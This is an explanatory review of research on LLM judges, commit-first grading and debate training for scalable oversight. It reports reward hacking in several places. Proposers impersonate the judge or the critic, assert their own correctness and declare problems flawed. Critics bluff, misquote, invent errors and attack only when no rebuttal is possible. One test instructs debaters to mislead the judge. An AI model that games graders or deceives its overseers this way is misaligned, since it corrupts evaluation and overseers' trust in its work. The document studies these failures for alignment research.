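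Suppose that the judge's own answer does not depend on the policy's. It can then accept a wrong answer only if it has made a mistake that leads to the same result. This can't happen more often than the judge is wrong, so:

FPR ≤ 1 − solve accuracy

Here solve accuracy is how often the judge correctly solves problems that the policy got wrong. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, which gives a limit of 7%. The measured rate was lower because two wrong answers to the same problem often differ. The 71.9% rate under the earlier instructions was about ten times the limit. If that judge did solve each problem and compare the results, seeing the policy's answer must have influenced its own.

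Zhou also hid the policy's answer from the judge and used this version as the reward in self-play. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the new reward prevented the inflation but didn't teach the policy to solve more problems. It also worked in three runs with the Gemma policy and Qwen3-4B as the judge. In that comparison, the ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens while the new one could reason for up to 2,048, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra reasoning.

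A weak judge gains much less from committing first, because the limit on its false positives is high. If it solves only 30% of the problems, it could accept up to 70% of wrong answers. Zhou tested this on programming problems without any training. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each problem, a judge selected the one it rated highest, and hidden tests checked whether that program worked. When the same small model was the judge, committing first raised the gap from 0.588 to 0.637. Most of its own solutions were wrong, and since it had also written the candidates, it probably repeated some of their mistakes. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, committing first lowered the gap from 0.378 to 0.227.

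Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a similar threshold in an earlier study, *Do Before You Judge*, in which they showed 11 judges their own answers as a reference. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, this beat ordinary judging only for judges that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues warned that a judge could reject a correct answer because its own was wrong.

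### When the judge's own answer is wrong

A judge that commits to an answer first is in effect an answer key with mistakes. For example, a judge that counts 1 as a prime will put the sum of the primes below 20 at 78, so it will accept every answer of 78 and reject the correct answer, 77. The policy earns the most reward by always giving the judge's answer. If the judge commits to a single answer per question and training reaches this optimum, the policy's accuracy equals the judge's.

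In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) tested what happens in practice with a search over computer programs. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for 12 rounds, and the two best from each round served as examples for the next. Half of a program's score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted a program as a failure of the evaluation if it scored at least 0.8 but failed a set of hidden tests.

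One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. With an ordinary judge, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored highly but were wrong. A typical one merged the ranges 1–2 and 3–4, which do not touch. The judge found the line responsible, correctly described what it did, and gave it as a reason for full marks. When the judge had to commit to its own program first, failures fell to zero in both runs.

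On a second task, reading durations written as text, committing first made the results worse. Failures rose from 37 and 41 in the two ordinary runs to 50 and 75. The judge's own program accepted badly formed durations and passed only two-thirds of the hidden tests. In one run, the programs also ended up passing exactly two-thirds, while their average score was 0.99. In the other, they recovered and passed 96%.

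Gozel suggests asking the judge to solve a few tasks before relying on it, and checking its solutions against hidden tests. This cost pennies. Neither of the two judges tested could solve the duration task in three attempts. On the task with ranges, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded once in three attempts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time and, as an ordinary judge, was fooled by only 4 of 96 programs. These figures suggest that the earlier success was partly luck. Opus usually failed the task with ranges, but in the run where Gozel recorded the program it committed to, that program was correct. With a different program, the search might have rewarded the same bug.

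These results agree with Zhou's formula, which limits false positives only as far as the judge can solve the problem. They come from four small tasks, two of which the generator solved so easily that the judge had no wrong answers to accept. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated graders. But the warning applies to current practice. Gozel examined 24 default judge set-ups in widely used software and found none that had the judge commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate's. Nine told the judge to work through the problem while looking at the candidate's answer, as did the instructions that had failed for Zhou.

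### Where answers cannot be matched

In Zhou's experiments, no critic argues against the policy's answers. A critic might have pointed out that 5, 8 and 28 add up to 41, and debate experiments test whether training a critic helps. Most of the self-play training also used grade-school mathematics, and the programming results came from selecting among existing programs.

Committing first also works only when a program can check whether two answers match. Two good essays are rarely identical, so a judge that has written its own essay still has to decide whether a different one is good. Zhou suggests that the judge could instead commit to a list of criteria or a set of tests, but has not tried this. The judge would still have to decide whether an essay met the criteria, and a policy could learn to exploit mistakes in those decisions.

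## Debates optimised by choosing among samples

Training a critic takes a lot of compute, and a failed run does not show whether the debate rules or the training settings were at fault. Testing with best-of-N sampling takes less. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) took the best of 16 arguments from GPT-4-Turbo and measured how well a judge then answered questions about a text it could not see.

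Debate training is meant to produce a better proposer, so it is also worth measuring whether the selected answers are correct. Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, measured this in 2026 by applying best-of-N to every turn of a debate.

### Selecting from the last turn to the first

The researchers compared a judge working alone with a debate that adds a critic, and with a longer debate that also adds a rebuttal. For each question, the longest version works like this:

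1. The proposer writes 50 answers, the critic writes 50 critiques of each answer, and the proposer writes 20 rebuttals to each critique.
2. A fixed judge reads every branch and replies "yes" or "no". The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
3. For each critique, a program selects rebuttals with high scores.
4. For each answer, it selects critiques that leave the answer with a low score.
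5. It selects the answers whose scores are still high.

The program works backwards because an answer is only as good as its score after the critiques it will face. As an invented example, take two answers to the question about the primes below 20, with two critiques of each and no rebuttals:

| Answer | Score after critique 1 | Score after critique 2 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 (correct) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
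| 78 (wrong) | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.525 | 0.20 |

The second critique of 78 is that 1 is not a prime. A critic that always picks the more damaging critique leaves 77 with a score of 0.60 and 78 with 0.20, so the proposer chooses 77. A critic that picks at random leaves average scores of 0.65 and 0.525, so the proposer still chooses 77, but by a smaller margin.

The actual procedure is less absolute than this. It calculates how often each item would win if someone drew n items at random from the pool and kept the best. For an item ranked r from the bottom in a pool of N, the probability is:

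(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

With 50 answers and n = 10, the top answer is chosen 18% of the time and one of the top ten is chosen 89% of the time. The researchers can therefore increase the optimisation pressure on one player at a time without generating new text.

### Code, puzzles and proofs

The longest debates took about 52,500 model calls per question and cost around $500, so Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions. They came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about patterns in coloured grids) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a proof-checking language). The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had answered each question correctly in 5% to 60% of its attempts. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker model.

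Selecting answers using only a weak judge can improve accuracy on one task and reduce it on another. When the program did this on the ten programming questions, the judge's scores rose but accuracy fell. On the grid puzzles, the same kind of selection raised accuracy by about 20 points.

Adding a critic reversed the damage on the programming questions. The critic lowered the judge's scores and raised the accuracy of the selected answers on both these questions and the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming questions and puzzles, but on the Lean proofs it raised the judge's scores and lowered accuracy. The researchers do not explain this. The judge could not run Lean, so it may have had little evidence to weigh against a confident defence.

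Some of the benefit could have come from the extra text rather than the argument. To check this, the researchers removed the other turns and gave the proposer a thinking budget equal to the length of the longest debate. Debate did better on programming and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on Lean. The main results also held with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions chosen more or less at random.

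### Why optimising the critic made no visible difference

Selecting the most damaging critiques made no detectable difference to accuracy on any of the three task sets, compared with using a critic that only followed a prompt. Selecting the best rebuttals made no detectable difference either.

The experiment could still have missed a small benefit. If the program selects among only a few answers, a better critic has little room to raise accuracy. With a proposer that is right 30% of the time, even a perfect judge can raise best-of-2 accuracy to only 51%. Mild selection among critiques mostly leaves the answers in the same order, as in the example above. Strong selection can change the order, but it makes each answer's score noisier because the score then depends on only a handful of the 50 critiques. For the programming questions with rebuttals, the optimised critic seemed to help slightly,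 but the uncertainty was too large to tell if the effect was real. On two of the three task sets, accuracy was also close to its maximum without an optimised critic.

Results varied more between questions than the averages suggest. The optimised critic helped on five of the ten programming questions, where the stronger critiques tended to include a worked counterexample. One of these questions asks how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. The proposer's formula gave the right answer for the sample in the question but was wrong in general. For two arms of length 1, it gives 6, but the correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first end and then an average of four to reach the other.

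One critique of this formula calculated 6 for that case and conceded that the formula matched, and the judge's score stayed at 0.59. Another calculated 4 and said the formula was wrong, and the score fell to 0. The second critique had found a real counterexample but got its value wrong, and the judge accepted the incorrect calculation.

The debaters had no private reasoning, which put the critic at a further disadvantage. It often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust it. The prompt worsened this problem by not allowing the critic to concede that an answer was correct.

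A follow-up comment under Arcadia Alignment's post helps explain why the unoptimised critic did so well. The critic's score for an answer was the average over all 50 critiques, and this averaging had a large effect. Selecting the most damaging critiques added very little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal. In the small example above, 77 would beat 78 only half the time if each answer were scored on one randomly chosen critique, but it always wins when the scores are averaged. A training run with one critique per answer would therefore get a noisier reward than these results suggest.

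### The same effect in a game with pixels

An adversary can also help by making it harder to choose evidence that fools the judge. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* tests this with a version of the 2018 pixel game. A fixed judge sees 4 of an image's 36 cells and has to identify what the image shows. In consultancy, a single player names a label and picks all four cells to support it. In debate, an opponent picks two of the four.

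A program calculates the players' best possible moves, so the players do not learn. The experimenters weaken them by making them choose at random among the top-ranked moves. Across six sets of images, going from random to perfect play lowered the accuracy of the single player's label by 3.1 to 22.8 points. With an opponent, the change in accuracy ranged from a 4.0-point drop to a 1.8-point gain.

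Debate barely beat a much simpler method, though. Averaging the judge's verdict over every possible choice of four cells, with no players, came within 2.9 points of debate between equally strong players. The opponent mostly kept the first player away from the rare sets of cells that fool the judge. This result depends on random cells being informative, which they often are in a picture of a digit, whereas a few random lines from a long book would rarely answer a question about it.

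### When a critique improves the verdict

Selecting samples by a judge's verdicts can work only if those verdicts are informative, and a critique does not always make them more informative. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested whether a critique helps, without selecting among samples. In each of five pairings, a stronger model wrote an answer, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1. The baseline was consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer unopposed.

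The paper scores verdicts by macro-F1. For each kind of verdict, acceptance or rejection, F1 is:

2 × correct verdicts of that kind / (2 × correct verdicts of that kind + all wrong verdicts)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. It penalises a judge that accepts every answer. If 60.8% of answers are correct, such a judge is right 60.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

Debate improved macro-F1 in three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. The table gives the differences in points out of 100. The critic's lead is its macro-F1 minus that of the judge when the judge reads only the answer, worked out from the paper's published results. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict:

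| Task | Debaters | Judge | Critic's lead | Gain from debate | Checking in consultancy | Checking in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +19 | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +18 | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +12 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | −6 | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
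| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +1 | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Two conditions separate the successes from the failures. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the criticism before accepting or dismissing it. A model's ability to verify answers better than it produces them is not enough, because it was present in all five pairings.

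One programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted totals that no tree can have. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem and approved the program. When the critic pointed out that the total must be at least 2n − 1, the judge made up a test with three nodes and a total of 3. The program built a tree with a total of 5, so the judge rejected the program.

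In a debate between the gpt-oss models, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge replied with a table that listed a special rule for this case, which the program did not have. It then accepted the program with 99% confidence.

### Which errors the critic removed

Debate improved on consultancy mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. With the larger Qwen pairing, accepted wrong answers fell from 16.0% of all problems to 8.7%, while rejected correct answers stayed at about 3.5%. The judge's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, fell from about 61% to about 33%. By the formula for sampling until the grader accepts, this would raise the limit on accuracy from about 81% to 89%.

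However, it matters how strict the judge was to begin with. Claude Opus 4.5 was too strict when it saw only the answer. Adding the critic's opening speech raised its acceptance rate by 33 percentage points for correct answers and 8.5 points for wrong ones.

In the three successful pairings, dropping the rebuttals left the judge's verdict unchanged on 94% to 99% of problems. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that rebuttals helped on programming questions and puzzles. One possible explanation is that Arcadia's critic had to attack every answer, so the proposer needed a chance to correct unfair objections, whereas the critic in this experiment could agree with the proposer.

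### How far to trust the two conditions

Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two, so with only five pairings we can't tell which condition matters more. The evidence that judges checked the criticism is weaker than the evidence for the critic's lead, because it relies on Claude Opus's classifications of the judges' behaviour in the transcripts, which nobody had compared with human ones. The two pairings that appeared to fail may still have produced gains of up to about 3 to 5 points.

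A follow-up test supports the condition about the critic's lead. When a 122-billion-parameter Qwen judge replaced the 35-billion-parameter one, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge did much better without a critic while the verdicts in debate were about as good as before. Part of the original gain came from the instructions, which told the judge to be suspicious of the proposer and so lowered its score in consultancy. With simpler instructions, the smaller judge gained only 7.3 points from debate.

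Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added three pairings on mathematics problems to their paper's results and reported that debate beat consultancy in five of the eight. Compared with a judge that sees only the answer, which is the usual alternative in training, debate was clearly ahead in four. On mathematics, for example, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 in consultancy, 0.746 in debate and 0.750 when it saw only the answer. The proposer's defence had misled the judge in consultancy, and debate merely undid the harm.

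A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 may favour debate because it gives higher scores to judges that accept and reject in more equal numbers. Elasky and colleagues therefore recalculated the results with plain accuracy, which rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three original successes. All five gains were also significant by Youden's J, which guessing cannot raise.

Elasky and colleagues also found that even the successful judges relied heavily on the critic. The judge in the larger Qwen pairing had a recall (the share of cases it identifies correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of this drop must come from problem difficulty, since critics make mistakes on the harder problems. But they conclude that much of the judges' apparent checking is probably just acceptance of the critic's answer. If so, the gain from debate would depend mainly on how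 often the critic is right, and training that taught the critic to win by means other than being right could remove that gain.

### What samples cannot contain

Best-of-10 can make an answer at most ten times as likely, because the answer still has to be among the ten samples. The lone colon in the earlier example, which the policy wrote once in a million answers, would appear in a pool of 50 answers for about one question in 20,000. An experiment with 28 questions would almost certainly not sample it, but a long training run might sample it and reinforce it.

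Selection also treats each question separately, whereas training changes one model for all of them. Training can therefore turn a phrase that slightly raises the judge's score on every question into a general habit. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot reveal such habits, but they occur in practice. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic instead of prompting one, it learned to write in capitals and demand that the judge reject the answer.

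Arcadia Alignment defends the method by noting that selection raised the judge's scores by more than 20 points and was strong enough to lower accuracy on some tasks. It says that success with samples is necessary but not sufficient for a debate format to succeed in training. It may not be necessary, because training can teach a critic skills that its samples lack. On one programming question, optimising the critic lowered accuracy because even its strongest critiques lacked a working counterexample, which a trained critic might learn to find.

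## Reinforcement learning in debate with a frozen judge

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) ran the first experiment to find a benefit from training debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, they gave two copies of a small Llama model a multiple-choice question about a short story and assigned one copy the correct answer to defend and the other a wrong answer. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts, could not see the story and had to rely on the passages the debaters quoted. Training could not improve the debaters' answers, which were assigned, so the experiment measured success by how often the judge chose the correct side.

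Arnesen and colleagues found that training debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. When they trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, it became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy showed no trend. The debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story after training, which gave the judge more evidence. Refutation mattered less, since the judge was right in 77% of debates and in 75% of cases where it read speeches for both answers from models that had never seen the other side's arguments.

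A developer who wants correct answers has to let the proposer choose what to argue. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in August 2026 and measured how often the proposer's answers were correct.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was smaller and stayed frozen. The problems came from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, and half of them were used only for validation. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training the judge was weaker than the policy it graded.

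As described at the start, one model plays both Alice, the proposer, and Bob, the critic, and the judge votes eight times. Each training example trains only one turn. The program picks that turn at random, generates the earlier turns once, then samples several versions of the chosen turn and continues the debate from each version to a verdict. All the versions respond to the same text, so a higher reward mostly reflects a better version. In a two-turn debate, about half the examples train Alice's solutions and half train Bob's critiques.

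For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained the same policy on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and separately on rewards from an answer key. In the runs with a judge, they used the key only to measure accuracy.

### Measuring the judge during training

They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth:

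MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects.

In a hypothetical example, a judge grades 100 answers, 75 of which are correct. Early in training, it accepts 70 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones, giving a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.58. Later it accepts 74 of the correct answers and 22 of the wrong ones. The average reward has risen from 0.80 to 0.96, while the judge's accuracy has fallen from 85% to 77% and its MCC has dropped to 0.24. Accuracy understates the decline because a judge that accepts everything would still be right 75% of the time.

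MCC is closely related to Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. If p is the share of answers that are correct and s is the share the judge accepts, then:

MCC = J × √(p(1 − p) / (s(1 − s)))

MCC can therefore change when the policy improves, even if the judge's error rates do not. For a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, MCC is 0.53 when the policy is right 65% of the time, 0.52 at 75%, and 0.33 at 95%. This effect is small over the range of accuracy in the Google DeepMind runs, so a large fall in MCC there means the judge was making more mistakes.

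### Where "45% of the gap" comes from

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while MCC fell steadily. Accuracy on the validation problems rose, peaked and then declined. With a critic, the reward rose less, MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peaks were:

| Source of reward | Runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 0.7263 |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 0.7474 |
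| Answer key | 1 | 0.7730 |

The answer key stands in for a perfect grader. Debate recovered this share of the distance between the judge alone and the key:

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 = 0.45

The percentage describes a gain of only about two points out of 100, and small errors in the peaks can change it substantially. Kenton and colleagues give a lower bound of 0.7369 for debate and 0.7585 for the answer key. Putting debate at its lower bound would cut the percentage to 23%, and putting the answer key at its lower bound would raise it to 66%. The statistical analysis also treats several answers to the same problem as independent evidence, so the true uncertainty is larger. It is fairly likely that debate reached a higher peak, but much less certain how much of the gap it closed.

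Kenton and colleagues think the stability matters more than the two points. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, and so doesn't know when to stop training. Training too long with the judge alone lowers accuracy, but with debate it lowered accuracy only slightly in these runs.

Some of that stability may have come from slower training. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. Smaller and fewer updates would delay reward hacking even without a critic, but they would not as easily explain why the two kinds of training produced such different solutions.

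### What the players learned

Without a critic, Alice learned to persuade the judge. She asserted her own correctness, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed. She also wrote comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who was not taking part. About 90% of her solutions contained this impersonation by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

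In one problem from these runs, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary types the top one whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch. How many typing orders are possible for the afternoon? Alice reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might be left, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and that letter 9 would always come first. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon. If k of the earlier letters are left, there are k + 2 possible orders, and summing over all the combinations gives 704. The judge retraced Alice's steps, repeated her assumption and accepted 128.

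A critic could catch this kind of error. In a late debate with a 100-word limit on critiques, Alice had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers, and answered about 15.86. Bob objected that her method needs an equation with three positive solutions, and that at this value the equation has only one. He was right (the true minimum is about 15.97), and the judge rejected her answer.

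Bob often pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but some of his critiques were weaker, quibbling over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. He frequently conceded that Alice was right early in training but rarely did by the end. Kenton and colleagues tried one prompt that told him to confirm correct solutions and another that told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. After training he behaved the same way under both, presumably because the reward was the same.

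To see whether the players were still improving, the researchers matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%. After that the results were fairly stable, with no clear sign of the players cycling through strategies. Accuracy levelled off at about the same time Alice stopped improving.

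Persuasion also seems to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematics does. The policy trained on the answer key earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones, and this gap widened a great deal with only 20% of the training data. For policies trained on the judge's verdicts, the gap was smaller and widened less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that exploiting a weakness in the judge may work on almost any question, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some. If so, a policy that learns to exploit the judge on a few questions could soon do it on most.

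### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

A judge that can't solve the problems itself should depend more on the debate. To test this, the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, MCC held up better with a critic than without one, and best when Alice could also reply to Bob. Accuracy followed the same order, and with the reply it nearly matched the standard judge's accuracy with a critic alone. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, the reply had made no difference.

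With the weakened judge and a reply, MCC started lower than with the standard judge and no reply, but fell at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast MCC falls may matter more than its level. This fits the theory for random errors, in which a low J only slows learning, but a J that keeps falling eventually reaches zero.

The debates were less impressive than the accuracy figures. Against the weakened judge, Bob mostly bluffed, and sometimes misquoted Alice or falsely accused her of misreading the problem. Alice answered in equally forceful language, but the judge still went back to checking mathematical details once it had both sides. Alice's reply may have helped because a critic that bluffs gives the proposer something to correct.

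### Players with instructions to mislead

In another test, the researchers told Alice to give a wrong final answer and hide the mistake. At first she obeyed, though she sometimes mentioned the instruction in her visible solution. Her accuracy started much lower than usual, but training raised it to about the same peak as in runs with normal instructions, with or without a critic. By then her solutions looked like those from runs without the instruction. Kenton and colleagues think solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge.

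With the weakened judge, Bob was also told to argue for the wrong verdict. Throughout training, he kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them, so MCC was worse than in ordinary debates. Alice's accuracy still rose to about the same peak. One possible reason is that Bob's false accusations reduced the rewards for correct and incorrect solutions by similar amounts, which would leave correct ones with higher rewards.

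The researchers call this a relatively mild test because a prompt differs from a goal that a model acquired in training. Brown, Kirch and colleagues also found that when a model is instructed to underperform, training removes this behavior more slowly in longer debates.

### Why the critic had a word limit

All the debate results above depend on a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words for each critique, which the researchers enforced by subtracting reward in proportion to the number of words over the limit. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues add in their post about the work that accuracy then collapsed.

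A critic that always wins is useless for training the proposer because every solution earns almost the same reward. Any remaining differences may reflect which solutions best withstand the critic's rhetoric, and those may not be the correct ones.

Bob has an advantage because he reads Alice's solution before he writes. He can tailor his critique to it, while Alice has to prepare for any critique he might make. Kenton and colleagues see this as partly intended, since it forces Alice to write a very convincing solution. But Bob can also use it to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues think that with current models and rules, judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training unless something restricts the players.

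Accuracy was similar with all three limits. At 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, but Alice's accuracy remained stable. Bob's private reasoning did not count towards the limit, so he could still search for mistakes at length, but some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain.

A developer could detect a complete takeover without an answer key, because Bob's win rate would be close to 100%. Choosing a good limit is harder. Kenton and colleagues say that balancing the game took care and repeated attempts, and they could check accuracy on their problems as they went. A developer working on a fuzzy task couldn't use accuracy to confirm that a limit had stopped the judge hacking rather than just made it less obvious.

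### Remedies that did not work

The researchers tried other changes besides the word limit. In one, they showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred, hoping that a correct solution would expose the flaws in a wrong one. The policy exploited this judge faster than the ordinary one, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. The researchers also asked Alice to write in short numbered steps so that the judge could check each one. Accuracy then peaked lower and fell faster, perhaps because the format interfered with her reasoning.

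Two changes to the debate, allowing draws and using a frozen model as the critic, also failed in preliminary runs. Neither did better than the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training Bob together with Alice is essential.

### The gap that remains

Debate levelled off about two and a half points below the answer key, and Kenton and colleagues say they do not know why. They investigated whether Bob could have been a better critic by freezing Alice and training Bob in two ways, both using the answer key. In one, Bob earned reward for correctly classifying Alice's solutions as right or wrong, and learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, Bob earned reward only when the judge reached the correct verdict, and improved slowly.

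Bob could therefore learn to recognise a wrong solution, but had trouble convincing the judge. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts may have varied too much to train on. The second task also differs from ordinary debate, because Bob had to defend Alice's correct solutions as well as attack her wrong ones. This result doesn't fully explain the plateau, but it suggests that better criticism would be of limited use with this judge.

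The rules may also have made the judge's job harder than necessary. The judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer, so even when Bob finds a real flaw, the judge may still have to solve the problem to know who should win. In the original argument for debate, the players narrow the dispute to a point that the judge can settle easily, but a 100-word critique of a whole solution often doesn't narrow it enough. Sharing one model between the two roles could be another cause, since what the model learns as Bob may interfere with what it learns as Alice. Training two models would avoid this but need twice the memory.

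### Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

In July 2026, a month before the Google DeepMind results, researchers in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, reported debate training in which the judge deteriorated badly. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the questions came from the harder levels of the MATH benchmark. They used two judges, the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B and a copy of the debaters' model. In the shorter debates the critic replied once to the proposer, and in the longer ones the proposer then answered the critique and the critic replied again. They also trained a proposer without a critic and another on the true answers. All the published curves come from a single random seed.

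The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, both kinds of debate produced accuracy between that of training without a critic and that of training on true answers, as the researchers had predicted. With the stronger judge, all four results were similar, probably because that judge could classify almost every answer correctly from the start.

Meanwhile, the weak judge's accuracy in the longer debates dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The stronger judge's accuracy fell in the same way, but more slowly. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive terms. In the longer debates, it often agreed with the proposer at first and attacked only in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer respond.

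It may seem odd that a proposer can learn from a judge that usually rejects correct answers. But only the comparison between answers to the same question matters. The MATS researchers sampled eight debates per question and subtracted the proposer's average reward from each of its rewards. If correct answers make up a share p of the attempts, the average advantages are:

correct answer: J × (1 − p)

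wrong answer: −J × p

The overall level of the rewards cancels out, which leaves only J. The following invented figures are for a question that the proposer gets right 80% of the time:

| | Early in training | After the critic learns to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30% | 5% |
| Verdicts that are right | 86% | 43% |
| Advantage of a correct answer | +0.12 | +0.05 |
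| Advantage of a wrong answer | −0.48 | −0.20 |

In the second column, the judge is wrong more often than right. Training still favours correct answers, though less than half as strongly. The MATS researchers explain that even a proposer that expects to lose does best by giving the strongest answer it can.

This works only if the judge still accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones on individual questions. If the critic drove every acceptance rate to zero, J would be zero and learning would stop, which may be what happened in the Google DeepMind runs without a word limit. With only eight debates per question, noise can also easily hide a small difference in acceptance rates. The proposer could still find wrong answers that hold up better against the critic's attacks than correct ones do.

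The effect of the judge's errors on training also depends on their direction. A proposer without a critic learns to get wrong answers accepted (false positives), while a critic learns to get correct answers rejected (false negatives). In the experiments with planted errors, systematic false negatives usually just slowed learning, but false positives that the policy could trigger often stalled or reversed it. The errors caused by the MATS critic were therefore the less harmful kind, at least for the proposer.

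### Did debate reduce hacking or make it worse?

Kenton and colleagues say that their own debates reduced reward hacking, whereas the MATS runs increased accuracy as reward hacking worsened. These statements rest on different comparisons, the first between debate and a judge alone, and the second between a judge late in training and the same judge at the start.

Whether a policy is reward hacking depends on the definition. Kenton and colleagues count any fall in MCC as reward hacking, so a judge that increasingly rejects correct answers is a clear case. If reward hacking means that reward rises while accuracy stalls or falls, the MATS critic exploited the judge, but the proposer was not reward hacking.

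Once these differences are set aside, the two groups agree on a good deal. In both experiments, a critic with enough room to write learned to win by persuasion. They differ on what happened to the proposer, whose accuracy collapsed at Google DeepMind and rose in the MATS runs. Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

| | Google DeepMind | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard for the policy, which started below 67% | Easier, with little room to improve |
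| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama-3.1-8B, or the policy's own model |
| Length of critiques | At most 150 words in the main runs | Up to 768 tokens |
| Repetition | Three runs without a critic, four with one | One random seed |

Kenton and colleagues consider the difficulty of the problems the most important factor. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH questions and judge most of the answers, and they think this is why the MATS researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the rise in accuracy could come from the model learning to fit solutions it already knew within that limit. A policy can probably learn to do this even from a poor judge. Learning new mathematics takes longer, which gives the critic more time to ruin the reward.

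Kenton and colleagues also updated all of the policy's parameters, which they name as a further difference from the MATS work. This allows larger changes in both mathematical skill and persuasion. The MATS runs were also small, at an estimated $250 for 100 steps, and accuracy might have fallen if they had continued. The MATS researchers say they put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the proposer without a critic, so that comparison may favor debate.

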